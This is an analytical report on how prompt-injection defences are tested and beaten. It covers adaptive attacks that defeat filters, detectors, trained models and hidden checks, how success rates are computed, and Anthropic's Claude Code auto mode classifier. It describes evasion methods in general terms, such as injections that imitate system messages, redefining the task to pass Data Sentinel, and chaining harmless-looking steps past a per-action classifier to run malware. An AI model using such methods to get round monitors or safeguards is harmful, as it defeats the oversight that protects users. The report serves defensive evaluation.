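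Automated scoring can reward attacks that reveal nothing about the defence being tested. The trained attacker raised its score against StruQ by repeating a string many times, which exploited a quirk of language models. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### What got through

The table gives attack success rates, measured on 80 AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model unless otherwise noted. The static attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. The last column covers the vendors, lists and courses discussed so far.

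| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Place in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | |
| Spotlighting | 28%; 1% on MetaSecAlign's model | 99% | Recommended by Microsoft; OWASP's template is similar |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21%; 4% on MetaSecAlign's model | 95% | Taught by Schulhoff; Salesforce links to articles on it |
| RPO | Not tested on AgentDojo | 98% on harmful requests | Not named |
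| StruQ | Not tested on AgentDojo | Every case tested | OWASP's cheat sheet links to it |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% in its makers' test; 5% here | 96% | Not named |
| Circuit Breakers | Not tested on AgentDojo | 100% on harmful requests | Not named |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | OWASP recommends filters in general |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | As for Protect AI |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | As for Protect AI |
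| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | Sold and recommended by Google Cloud |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no misses in its makers' test | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | Not named |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | Not named |

The common summary of this paper, that attack success rates rose from near zero to over 90%, is right for MetaSecAlign and nearly right for MELON, but the table shows that several other defences gave little protection even against ready-made attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting let through 28% of these attacks, compared with 30% for the model with no defence. Model Armor did no better, and PromptGuard barely did. The often-quoted figure of 1% for Spotlighting comes from combining it with MetaSecAlign's model, which let through only 5% on its own.

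The choice of model can make a defence look even more effective. None of the ready-made attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence in place. A vendor who tested a filter on that model with that template could truthfully report that no attack succeeded, even if the filter did nothing. The search attack had a 75% success rate against GPT-5 Mini without a defence.

Spotlighting may be slightly more effective than the table suggests. Nasr and colleagues describe it as using special delimiter tokens, which sounds like delimiting, the weakest of the three Spotlighting techniques. If so, the 99% figure doesn't directly measure the other two, datamarking and encoding. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting also cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, which seems at odds with the researchers' conclusion that such prompts add no robustness. Results varied a lot between runs, and they ran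 the search only once per task, so part of the drop may be due to chance. A defence that fails 47% of the time is too weak to rely on, but it may still have some value.

Some of the defences also made the agent worse at its ordinary work. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. It completed 59% with Model Armor, 39% with Protect AI's detector, and also 39% with PIGuard, the hardest of the detectors to beat.

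### Why each family failed

The prompt defences failed because an attacker can make use of the user's request instead of competing with it. In many successful attacks, the injected text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, which then becomes another reason to take that step. Schulhoff, whose 2024 lesson recommended prompt sandwiching, was one of the paper's five main contributors.

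The trained models had learned to resist the attacks they trained on, but the attacks that beat them mostly imitated the style of a system message. StruQ's filter doesn't catch these attacks, because they can sound official without using reserved markers. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Training helped classifiers only when the trainers generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against attacks of the same general kind.

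Many of the inputs that got past the detectors read like routine office notes about a company policy, like the restructuring memo in OpenAI's example. A detector can't block those without also blocking real notes, and these detectors already blocked too much. Using several detectors together didn't stop the attacks either, though layering different kinds of defence might work better.

The hidden checks failed even though their secrets were never revealed. The attacker got past Data Sentinel by redefining the task so that the model still passed the check. MELON assumes that injected text will have the same effect in both of its runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, and without any knowledge of how MELON worked, the search succeeded 76% of the time in finding inputs that worked only in the real run. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, it quickly found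 a way to make the two runs differ, and the rate rose to 95%. This illustrates Kerckhoffs's principle, since the attacker needed to know only the design.

People did better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while each scenario had at least one competitor who succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. But the best of the three individuals who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, and the competitors as a group generally needed fewer attempts than the search.

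### What the twelve results don't cover

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, using the attack they thought most likely to beat it and, where they could, the benchmark its makers had used. They warn that the attack success rates are therefore not comparable across defences. The 100% against Circuit Breakers and the 71% against PIGuard come from different tasks, models and definitions of success, so they don't show that PIGuard is the better defence. The seven add-on defences tested on AgentDojo are easier to compare, but the 80 tasks used, from three simulated workplaces, may not resemble a buyer's application.

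They left out defences, such as CaMeL, that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack would have failed against these in most of the chosen tasks, because nothing in the text could change the plan. They also didn't test Microsoft's Prompt Shields or AWS's filters. A buyer could reasonably expect similar results from products built in a similar way, but would need a test of the product itself to know.

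### Tests from 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* repeated the comparison in June 2026 with seven defences, two small open models and six adaptive attacks. On the smaller model, the most successful static attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The highest success rate against PIGuard rose from under 6% with static attacks to 50% with adaptive ones.

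The gap between the static and adaptive rates is probably real, but this experiment can't show how big it is, because the static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from the 40 vulnerable ones. Six per cent of 420 is about 25 cases. If most of those were among the 40, a static attack would also have succeeded on about half of the smaller set. That would be quite a coincidence, but the researchers could have ruled it out by reporting static rates for the 40 cases.

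Their more useful finding is that the success rate depends heavily on the attack. One adaptive attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 5% of cases and another in 25%, on the same 40 cases and the same model, so aport that says only that the defence was tested adaptively could describe either result.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) gives a clearer example of the same problem. JBShield measures two signals in a model's internal states, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if both are above a threshold. Its developers tested it against attacks they had modified to evade it, and reported that none succeeded. They didn't describe those attacks in detail, and Derya and Sunar couldn't find public code for them.

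Derya and Sunar tried again on Llama 3 8B, with full access to the model and the defence. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse got at most about 6% of its inputs through, because JBShield caught nearly all of them. An attack that only evaded the detector reached 50%. Combining the two reached 53.4%, and the combined attack had to suppress only one of the signals, since JBShield needs both to flag an input. That percentage excludes requests for which the attack produced no candidate input, and counting those, it succeeded on about 47 of 100 harmful requests. Against the full JBShield system, which also adjusts the model's internal states to restore its refusals, the attack reached 30.7%.

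JBShield's original evaluation followed the advice to test adaptively and still reached the wrong answer, as did those of the thirteen image defences. Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that held their own best attack to 7% success but requires 13 times the computation. The June team also proposes a new defence, which kept all six of the team's attacks below 10%. Both results are encouraging, but they come from teams attacking their own defences, as JBShield's original results did, and independent tests would be more convincing.

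*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 paper by Jain and colleagues at the machine learning conference ICML, shows that attackers succeed more often against stronger models when they get more tries. Attackers succeeded on the first try in 0% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and in 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 tries, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of contests, respectively. (The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures.) The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so the results don't show where they would level off. The models in these contests only produced text and had no tools to misuse.

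The same experiments offer some support for simple prompt defences. The researchers added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate from 40.7% to 25.9%. Attacks that relied on forged authority, such as a fake change to a reviewer's score, succeeded 13 times in 45 without the paragraph and never with it. Attempts to extract a password succeeded 18 times in 45 with or without it. A developer who tested the paragraph only on forged authority might well have concluded that it solved the problem.

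### Attackers without scores or large budgets

The attackers in these studies had information that criminals usually lack. Nasr and colleagues fed the detector's confidence score back to the search after every attempt, and Derya and Sunar could read the model's weights. A stranger who emails the letting agency can't see the score or the weights, and may not find out whether the assistant read the message.

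Ma and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker. It wasn't told which defence it faced, and its only feedback was how many times each injection succeeded. It had six rounds to improve a single injection that had to work whatever the user had asked for. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack success rate still rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%.

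These rates are far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found for PIGuard on a different model, so access and effort seem to matter a lot. Neither 71% nor 0% is a sound forecast for a buyer whose attackers will never see a score.

The success of attacks also depended heavily on what the user had asked for. Attacks on GPT-4o mini got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request spelled out the whole action, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as working through a to-do list. An injection on a to-do list can look like just another item, so a detector that searches for suspicious commands can miss it.

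The search allowed 800 queries, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro the median successful attack took only 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Someone at a letting agency may notice an attack before the 46th try, but an attacker targeting every business that uses the same product can open an account, rehearse in private and send only the version that works.

### Newer models

The base models that Nasr and colleagues used are now more than a year old, and models have become much better at resisting injections. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that the attacks in the usual benchmarks now almost never work on the best models. Attacks that people wrote in a public competition work on recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time.

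They then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 agents that share notes and have up to 320 tries between them. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the group got at least one injection past Gemini 4 Argon itself in 34 of 100 scenarios, past Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90, and past each of three open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) in 99.

This is a harder test than most deployed systems will face. The researchers switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside the model. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure, so the model couldn't detect an attack by spotting a dangerous action. In a smaller trial with harmful goals and those defences switched on, a version of the attacker limited to 25 queries broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

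Newer models have still become more resistant. Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 tries in 87% of the scenarios, compared with 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Weaker attacking models almost never beat Argon within 150 tries. But the same model did worse against a stronger attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of scenarios when the attacker used Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 34% when it used Argon. A vendor's robustness figure can therefore go out of date even if the product doesn't change, because attackers will have stronger models.

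### Casual attackers

A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still stop less determined ones. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence because detectors block some unsophisticated attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, PIGuard cut the success rate of the ready-made attack from 30% to zero, while Spotlighting cut it only to 28%.

The argument is also weaker for newer models, since many of them already resist casual attacks. Ma and colleagues found that the ready-made attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed. A detector can't improve much on that, but PIGuard and Protect AI's detector still reduced the number of ordinary tasks agents completed by between a quarter and a half, whichever model the agents used. A company with a recent model could easily lose that many completed tasks to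 stop attacks that would have failed anyway.

Some checks outside the model have held up against persistent attackers too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent tried more than 20,000 inputs against nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only defence that held was ordinary application code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This check was fairly easy to write, because a program can search for a secret it already knows. A check that recognises when hidden text has changed a CV ranking would be much harder to write.

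## What an attack success rate can support

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and testers decide which attacks to include and what counts as success. The same detector, PIGuard, let through none of the attacks in one test and 71% in another. A buyer who sees only the percentage can't tell which kind of test produced it.

### What goes into the fraction

Suppose a tester writes *n* scenarios, each with a user's request and a planted attack, and tries each scenario *k* times. The tester can report the share of attempts that succeeded,

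successful attempts / (*n* × *k*),

or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded,

scenarios broken at least once / *n*.

The share of scenarios broken is never lower than the share of attempts that succeed, and it can be far higher. Anthropic gives both figures in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the July 2026 report on the model's tests. Anthropic ran Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, 200 times on each of 40 coding scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. The 0.56% is the relevant figure for someone estimating how many emails in a mass mailing will work, while 13 in 40 is more relevant to someone facing a persistent attacker.

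The share of successful attempts and the number of broken scenarios can move in opposite directions. Anthropic repeated the test with probes, which are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With probes, the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The divergence is probably due to chance, but a less candid vendor could report only the figure that looked better.

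The choice of attacks matters at least as much. To compare models, Anthropic uses the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Its 1,130 attacks are competition entries that worked well across many models, so they are harder to resist than a random selection of entries. Participants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's result isn't comparable with the others. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

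Anthropic describes its Shade tests as adaptive, but the attacker in the coding test developed its attacks on earlier models and then tried them on Opus 5, which makes it a transfer attack. Transferring attacks can greatly lower their success rate, as Jain and colleagues found when they replayed successful inputs against other models. Anthropic calls its threat model "deliberately permissive" because real attackers rarely know the exact scenario or get 200 tries at it. That is fair, but anyone with a subscription can practise on the current model, which this attacker didn't do.

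Testers also have to decide what counts as a success and who judges it. When an image classifier labels a cat as a dog, everyone can agree it made a mistake. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that harm in free text is much more a matter of opinion, and that testers often leave the decision to another language model. Such a judge may count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even a useless one, which makes the rate too high. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, which makes the rate too low. If a defence filters replies with the same model the testers use as the judge, it will get a perfect score by definition.

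Tests of agents can avoid some of this, because a program can check whether money moved or a file left the computer. Anthropic's browser test works this way. But a program can only check for outcomes its author thought of, so it might miss an agent that wrote one false sentence into an otherwise accurate summary.

### Anthropic's evidence for auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer, and the developer can have it ask permission first. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call instead, and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes asking for approval. Probes also scan web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions.

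Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in mid-August 2026. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), claims that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure the company tested. Anthropic supports this comparative claim with far more data than vendors usually put in their documentation.

The strongest evidence is an experiment on human review in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused only 6 that auto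 mode allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A gap that wide among so many testers can't be luck. It may exaggerate the difference on real projects, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used, and if there were only a few, the 89% mostly reflects those few. But to match the classifier, developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant at work as the testers were. That is hard to believe, because Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data.

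The experiment therefore supports the comparative claim well, although tired people clicking "approve" are a weak alternative. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would have let through the other 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's data from real use is less convincing. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in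 auto mode, the auto mode percentage falls even if the amount of harm stays the same.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic used these to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier again with a second set that Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

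The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make the improvements, so the result on the second set alone would be a better guide to how the classifier handles new attacks. On that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If its miss rate there had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to nearly 8% (about 6% + 1.8%), so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

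Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test the whole system. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 indirect injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as a success if it would have led to an irreversible, harmful action, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI released a new version of that mode shortly before Anthropic published its post, and Anthropic says the update could change the result.

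A classifier can miss 7% of attacks even though the system that uses it stopped all 720. Apollo measured how the classifier responds when it is given a harmful action. In the Trajectory Labs test, a harmful action reached the classifier only if the model first followed the injected instructions and proposed it, which hardly ever happened.

### What zero out of 720 rules out

A test with no successes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each try has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* tries is

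(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If all 720 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.42%. If attacks like these succeeded more often than that, the chance of all 720 failing would be less than 5%.

But the 720 tries weren't independent, because Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. An agent that ignores a planted email once will probably ignore it the next time too. If every scenario gave the same result all ten times, the repeats would add no information, *n* would be 72, and the bound would be 4.1%, ten times higher.

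Anthropic's own results suggest that successes do cluster this way. When it ran Shade on tasks where the agent operates a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. The 4.1% bound is therefore safer to use, because it holds however closely the ten runs agree. It limits the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed at least once in ten tries, so attacks could still succeed every time in one scenario out of 25.

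The same arithmetic applies to a result that got a lot of attention in July. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes well beyond the data. Counting each scenario as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. A web agent may read thousands of pages a day, so even a rate well below that bound could matter if many of those pages contained attacks.

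All these bounds assume that the tested scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the reader will face. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the test included no attacker who learned from the replies of any of the three models tested. No bound calculated from the 720 results can cover other kinds of attack.

The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because it is mostly due to the models' own resistance to the attacks. With neither the classifier nor any approval prompts, an average of only 0.09% of the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, which auto mode would have reduced to 0. Even if auto mode had no effect, both successes would fall in the runs without it about a quarter of the time.

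The browser test gives better evidence that the safeguards work, because some of the models did badly without them. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios when it had no safeguards and in 1 with auto mode. For Mythos 5, the number fell from 71 to 0. The comparison slightly overstates auto mode's effect, because Anthropic removed the probes for the baseline, while Claude Cowork, the product used for the test, always runs with them. But the choice of baseline can't explain such a large drop unless the probes caused nearly all of it.

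### Rehberger's five runs

Johann Rehberger, who had reported the image leak to Microsoft, wanted to test the 0.00% figure against a targeted attack. On 26 August, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), he reported success rates of 60 to 80% in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. In the attack, the user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and the attacker's code ended up running on the user's computer.

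The percentages come from very few runs. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version worked in three of five and four of five. Three successes in five runs are compatible with any true rate from about 15% to 95%. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) gives the success rate as "up to 80%" of attempts, which is the best of the three results. Across all three, the attack worked in ten of fifteen runs.

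Rehberger acknowledges that the sample is small, but it was big enough for his purpose. One successful attack refutes a guarantee, and several successes in five runs show that the first wasn't a fluke. But even a thousand runs wouldn't have shown how often Claude Code's users will suffer such an attack, because that depends on how many websites try it and how often people send an agent to them.

Both results can be true. If each try of Rehberger's attack had a 0.42% chance of success, the chance of three or more successes in five tries would be less than one in a million. So his attack can't be typical of the group that Trajectory Labs sampled. It may be one of the rare scenarios that a sample of 72 can easily miss, but more likely it is a different kind of attack. It led the agent through a series of steps that each looked like ordinary work, and the harm came from the combination. Crosley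 explains that a classifier that checks one action at a time would not flag any step in such a series.

Willison had expected something similar. In his post of 8 August he described a software package whose set-up instructions look routine but include running a malicious program, and wrote that he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent such an attack. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's figures, and Rehberger published his result less than three weeks later.

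The Trajectory Labs test supports a claim about the attack success rate measured across 72 scenarios and three models. Rehberger's result doesn't contradict that claim, but it would refute a guarantee that auto mode stops attackers from running code, which Anthropic hadn't given. In its post, Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

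Constantin reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behavior was working as designed. Crosley, drawing on Rehberger's post, writes that Anthropic closed the bug report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. According to Crosley, Anthropic doesn't expect the classifier to catch a determined attacker who combines harmless-looking steps, and it treats operating-system isolation and network access limits as the real boundary.

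Anthropic's staff had sounded more confident than that. Willison recounts that Cat Wu said in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and that a colleague joked that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Rehberger cites a post in which another colleague, Boris Cherny, wrote that layered defences could reduce injection on unseen attacks to approximately zero. Anthropic hadn't seen the 72 scenarios before the test, so "unseen" is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean attacks of any new kind.

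Rehberger finds the 0.00% attack success rate hard to reconcile with the reply to his report. Crosley thinks the reply is honest and that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. They are both right about the effect on a developer, who would expect something close to a guarantee after seeing only the 0.00% chart, even though Anthropic, when pressed, claims only best-effort protection.

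Six days after Rehberger's post, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that approves fewer kinds of action automatically. It also prompts the user before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Crosley points out that Anthropic didn't claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

### Whether it was prompt injection

A reader on the forum Lobsters objected that Rehberger hadn't carried out a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the website. Willison (2026) agreed in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* and now prefers the term "confused environment attack". The website set up the agent's environment so that a sensible-looking action had a harmful result.

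The objection is sound under Anthropic's definition. The Opus 5 system card defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result, so Rehberger's success doesn't belong in the numerator of a prompt injection rate. It does fit the broader definition based on the user's intent, because the user wanted a summary and material from the website got the application to run a stranger's code.

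The dispute matters for whether Anthropic's claim was accurate, but that code runs on the person's computer either way. Someone who buys protection against web pages that take over an agent probably doesn't care whether the page did it with an instruction. If success is defined narrowly, a published rate can stay at zero while attackers move to methods the definition excludes.

The stronger claims about auto mode would not hold even under the narrow definition. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that prompt injections spread across a library's source code got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode, with Sonnet 5 among the affected models.

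### From one try to a hundred

Attackers rarely stop after one try, so a rate per try needs converting before a defender can use it. If tries are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, a single attack on Opus 5 works 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

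Real tries aren't independent, and the measured rates grow more slowly than this formula predicts. The table compares the measured and predicted rates for several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, which are from an older Gray Swan benchmark. The rest come from the Opus 5 system card. Since the tests differ, only the three models on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark can be compared with each other.

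| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Measured | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
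| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) | 66% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has broken the easy ones, further attempts are on scenarios that may never break. The formula assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to attack, so it overestimates how many will eventually break. The computer-use test is the extreme case, since every success came from one scenario.

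This is good for the average user but bad for anyone running the weak scenario. Fifteen successes in that scenario's 200 tries is a rate of 7.5%, fourteen times the average of 0.54%. At that rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries and is almost certain to succeed within a hundred. The average would badly mislead a company whose application resembles the weak scenario, and the company can't know which scenario its application resembles unless the vendor describes the scenarios.

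An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the formula predicts, since each try is then more likely to succeed than the last. The benchmark doesn't measure this, because its attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic reports results only up to 15 tries, so 18% after 100 tries is an extrapolation. The real figure is probably lower for the benchmark's own attacks, but it could be much higher for someone who keeps revising an attack on a single weak application.

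The number of tries a defender should assume depends on the application. A letting agency might notice a tenant who sends it a hundred strange emails. But an attacker could instead send one email to each of a hundred agencies that use the same model, and would have roughly the chance shown in the table of getting into at least one of them.

Published attack success rates have fallen quickly. Muse Spark was the most robust current model from another company in Anthropic's comparison, at 16.5% within 15 tries. The cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9%. In a later system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1, which came after Opus 5, its most robust model yet on the same benchmark. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and buyers have had trouble checking them against its rivals' own figures. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 didn't show how the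 model's rates changed over repeated attempts, and that Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

### Why a rate needs its false positives

A defence can get an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, just as it could get a perfect score on OWASP's test. The attack success rate is therefore informative only when reported with the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs or actions that the defence blocks.

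Anthropic's post on auto mode gives no false positive rate. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, but a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything, since people get work done with it. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users who adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). But enthusiastic adopters may have been more productive anyway, and output doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

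Anthropic also cites a figure from Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, where about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure can't support either half of that claim, because it doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Some blocks are clearly correct. For example, when someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, the classifier stopped it from using a role with full administrative control. To find out how often blocks are correct, someone would have to check a random sample by hand.

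Even when the false positive rate is low, most of the classifier's blocks can be mistakes, because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a week, of which 2 are dangerous, and the classifier catches 89% of dangerous calls. If it also blocks 1% of harmless calls (an invented figure), it will block about 10 harmless calls and fewer than 2 dangerous ones, so about 85% of its blocks will be mistakes. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 36% would be mistakes.

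People tend to switch off safeguards that keep interrupting them. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If auto mode blocked too many harmless actions, some users would go back to skipping permission checks, and the 89% figure would no longer apply to them.

Apollo's result is also harder to interpret without the rate of wrong blocks. Anthropic could have cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% simply by making the classifier stricter, which would also have produced more wrong blocks. But a classifier that was only stricter would still catch every attack it had caught before, and this one began to miss about 2% of those, which is a hint that Anthropic did more than make it stricter. Anthropic had also given it new information about the environment, which could help it tell dangerous actions from harmless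 ones. Testing both versions on a set of harmless sessions would have shown whether the classifier had become better at telling them apart or only stricter.

A false positive can itself be a security problem. In a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode allowed the steps that started a malicious program. Claude then noticed that it had let malware onto the computer and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command that would have shut it down.

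## Whether several layers add up to a guarantee

Because single defences are weak, most guidance recommends combining several, which security practitioners call defence in depth. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the company's security chief wrote that the browser had "overlapping guardrails" and, in the same statement, called prompt injection an unsolved problem (Fortune, 2025).

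The argument for using several layers is that each stops some attacks and different layers miss different ones, so hardly any attack gets past them all. People often compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Most defences stop some attacks, at least from casual attackers, but researchers have only recently begun to measure whether different language model defences miss different attacks.

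### The multiplication behind the argument

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and gives the formula that the advice assumes. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all *k* of them is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ.

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if all three miss the same attacks, together they miss 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. A buyer can't tell which case applies from the individual miss rates, because they are the same in both.

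For two layers, the exact joint miss rate is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With two layers that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% when *ρ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

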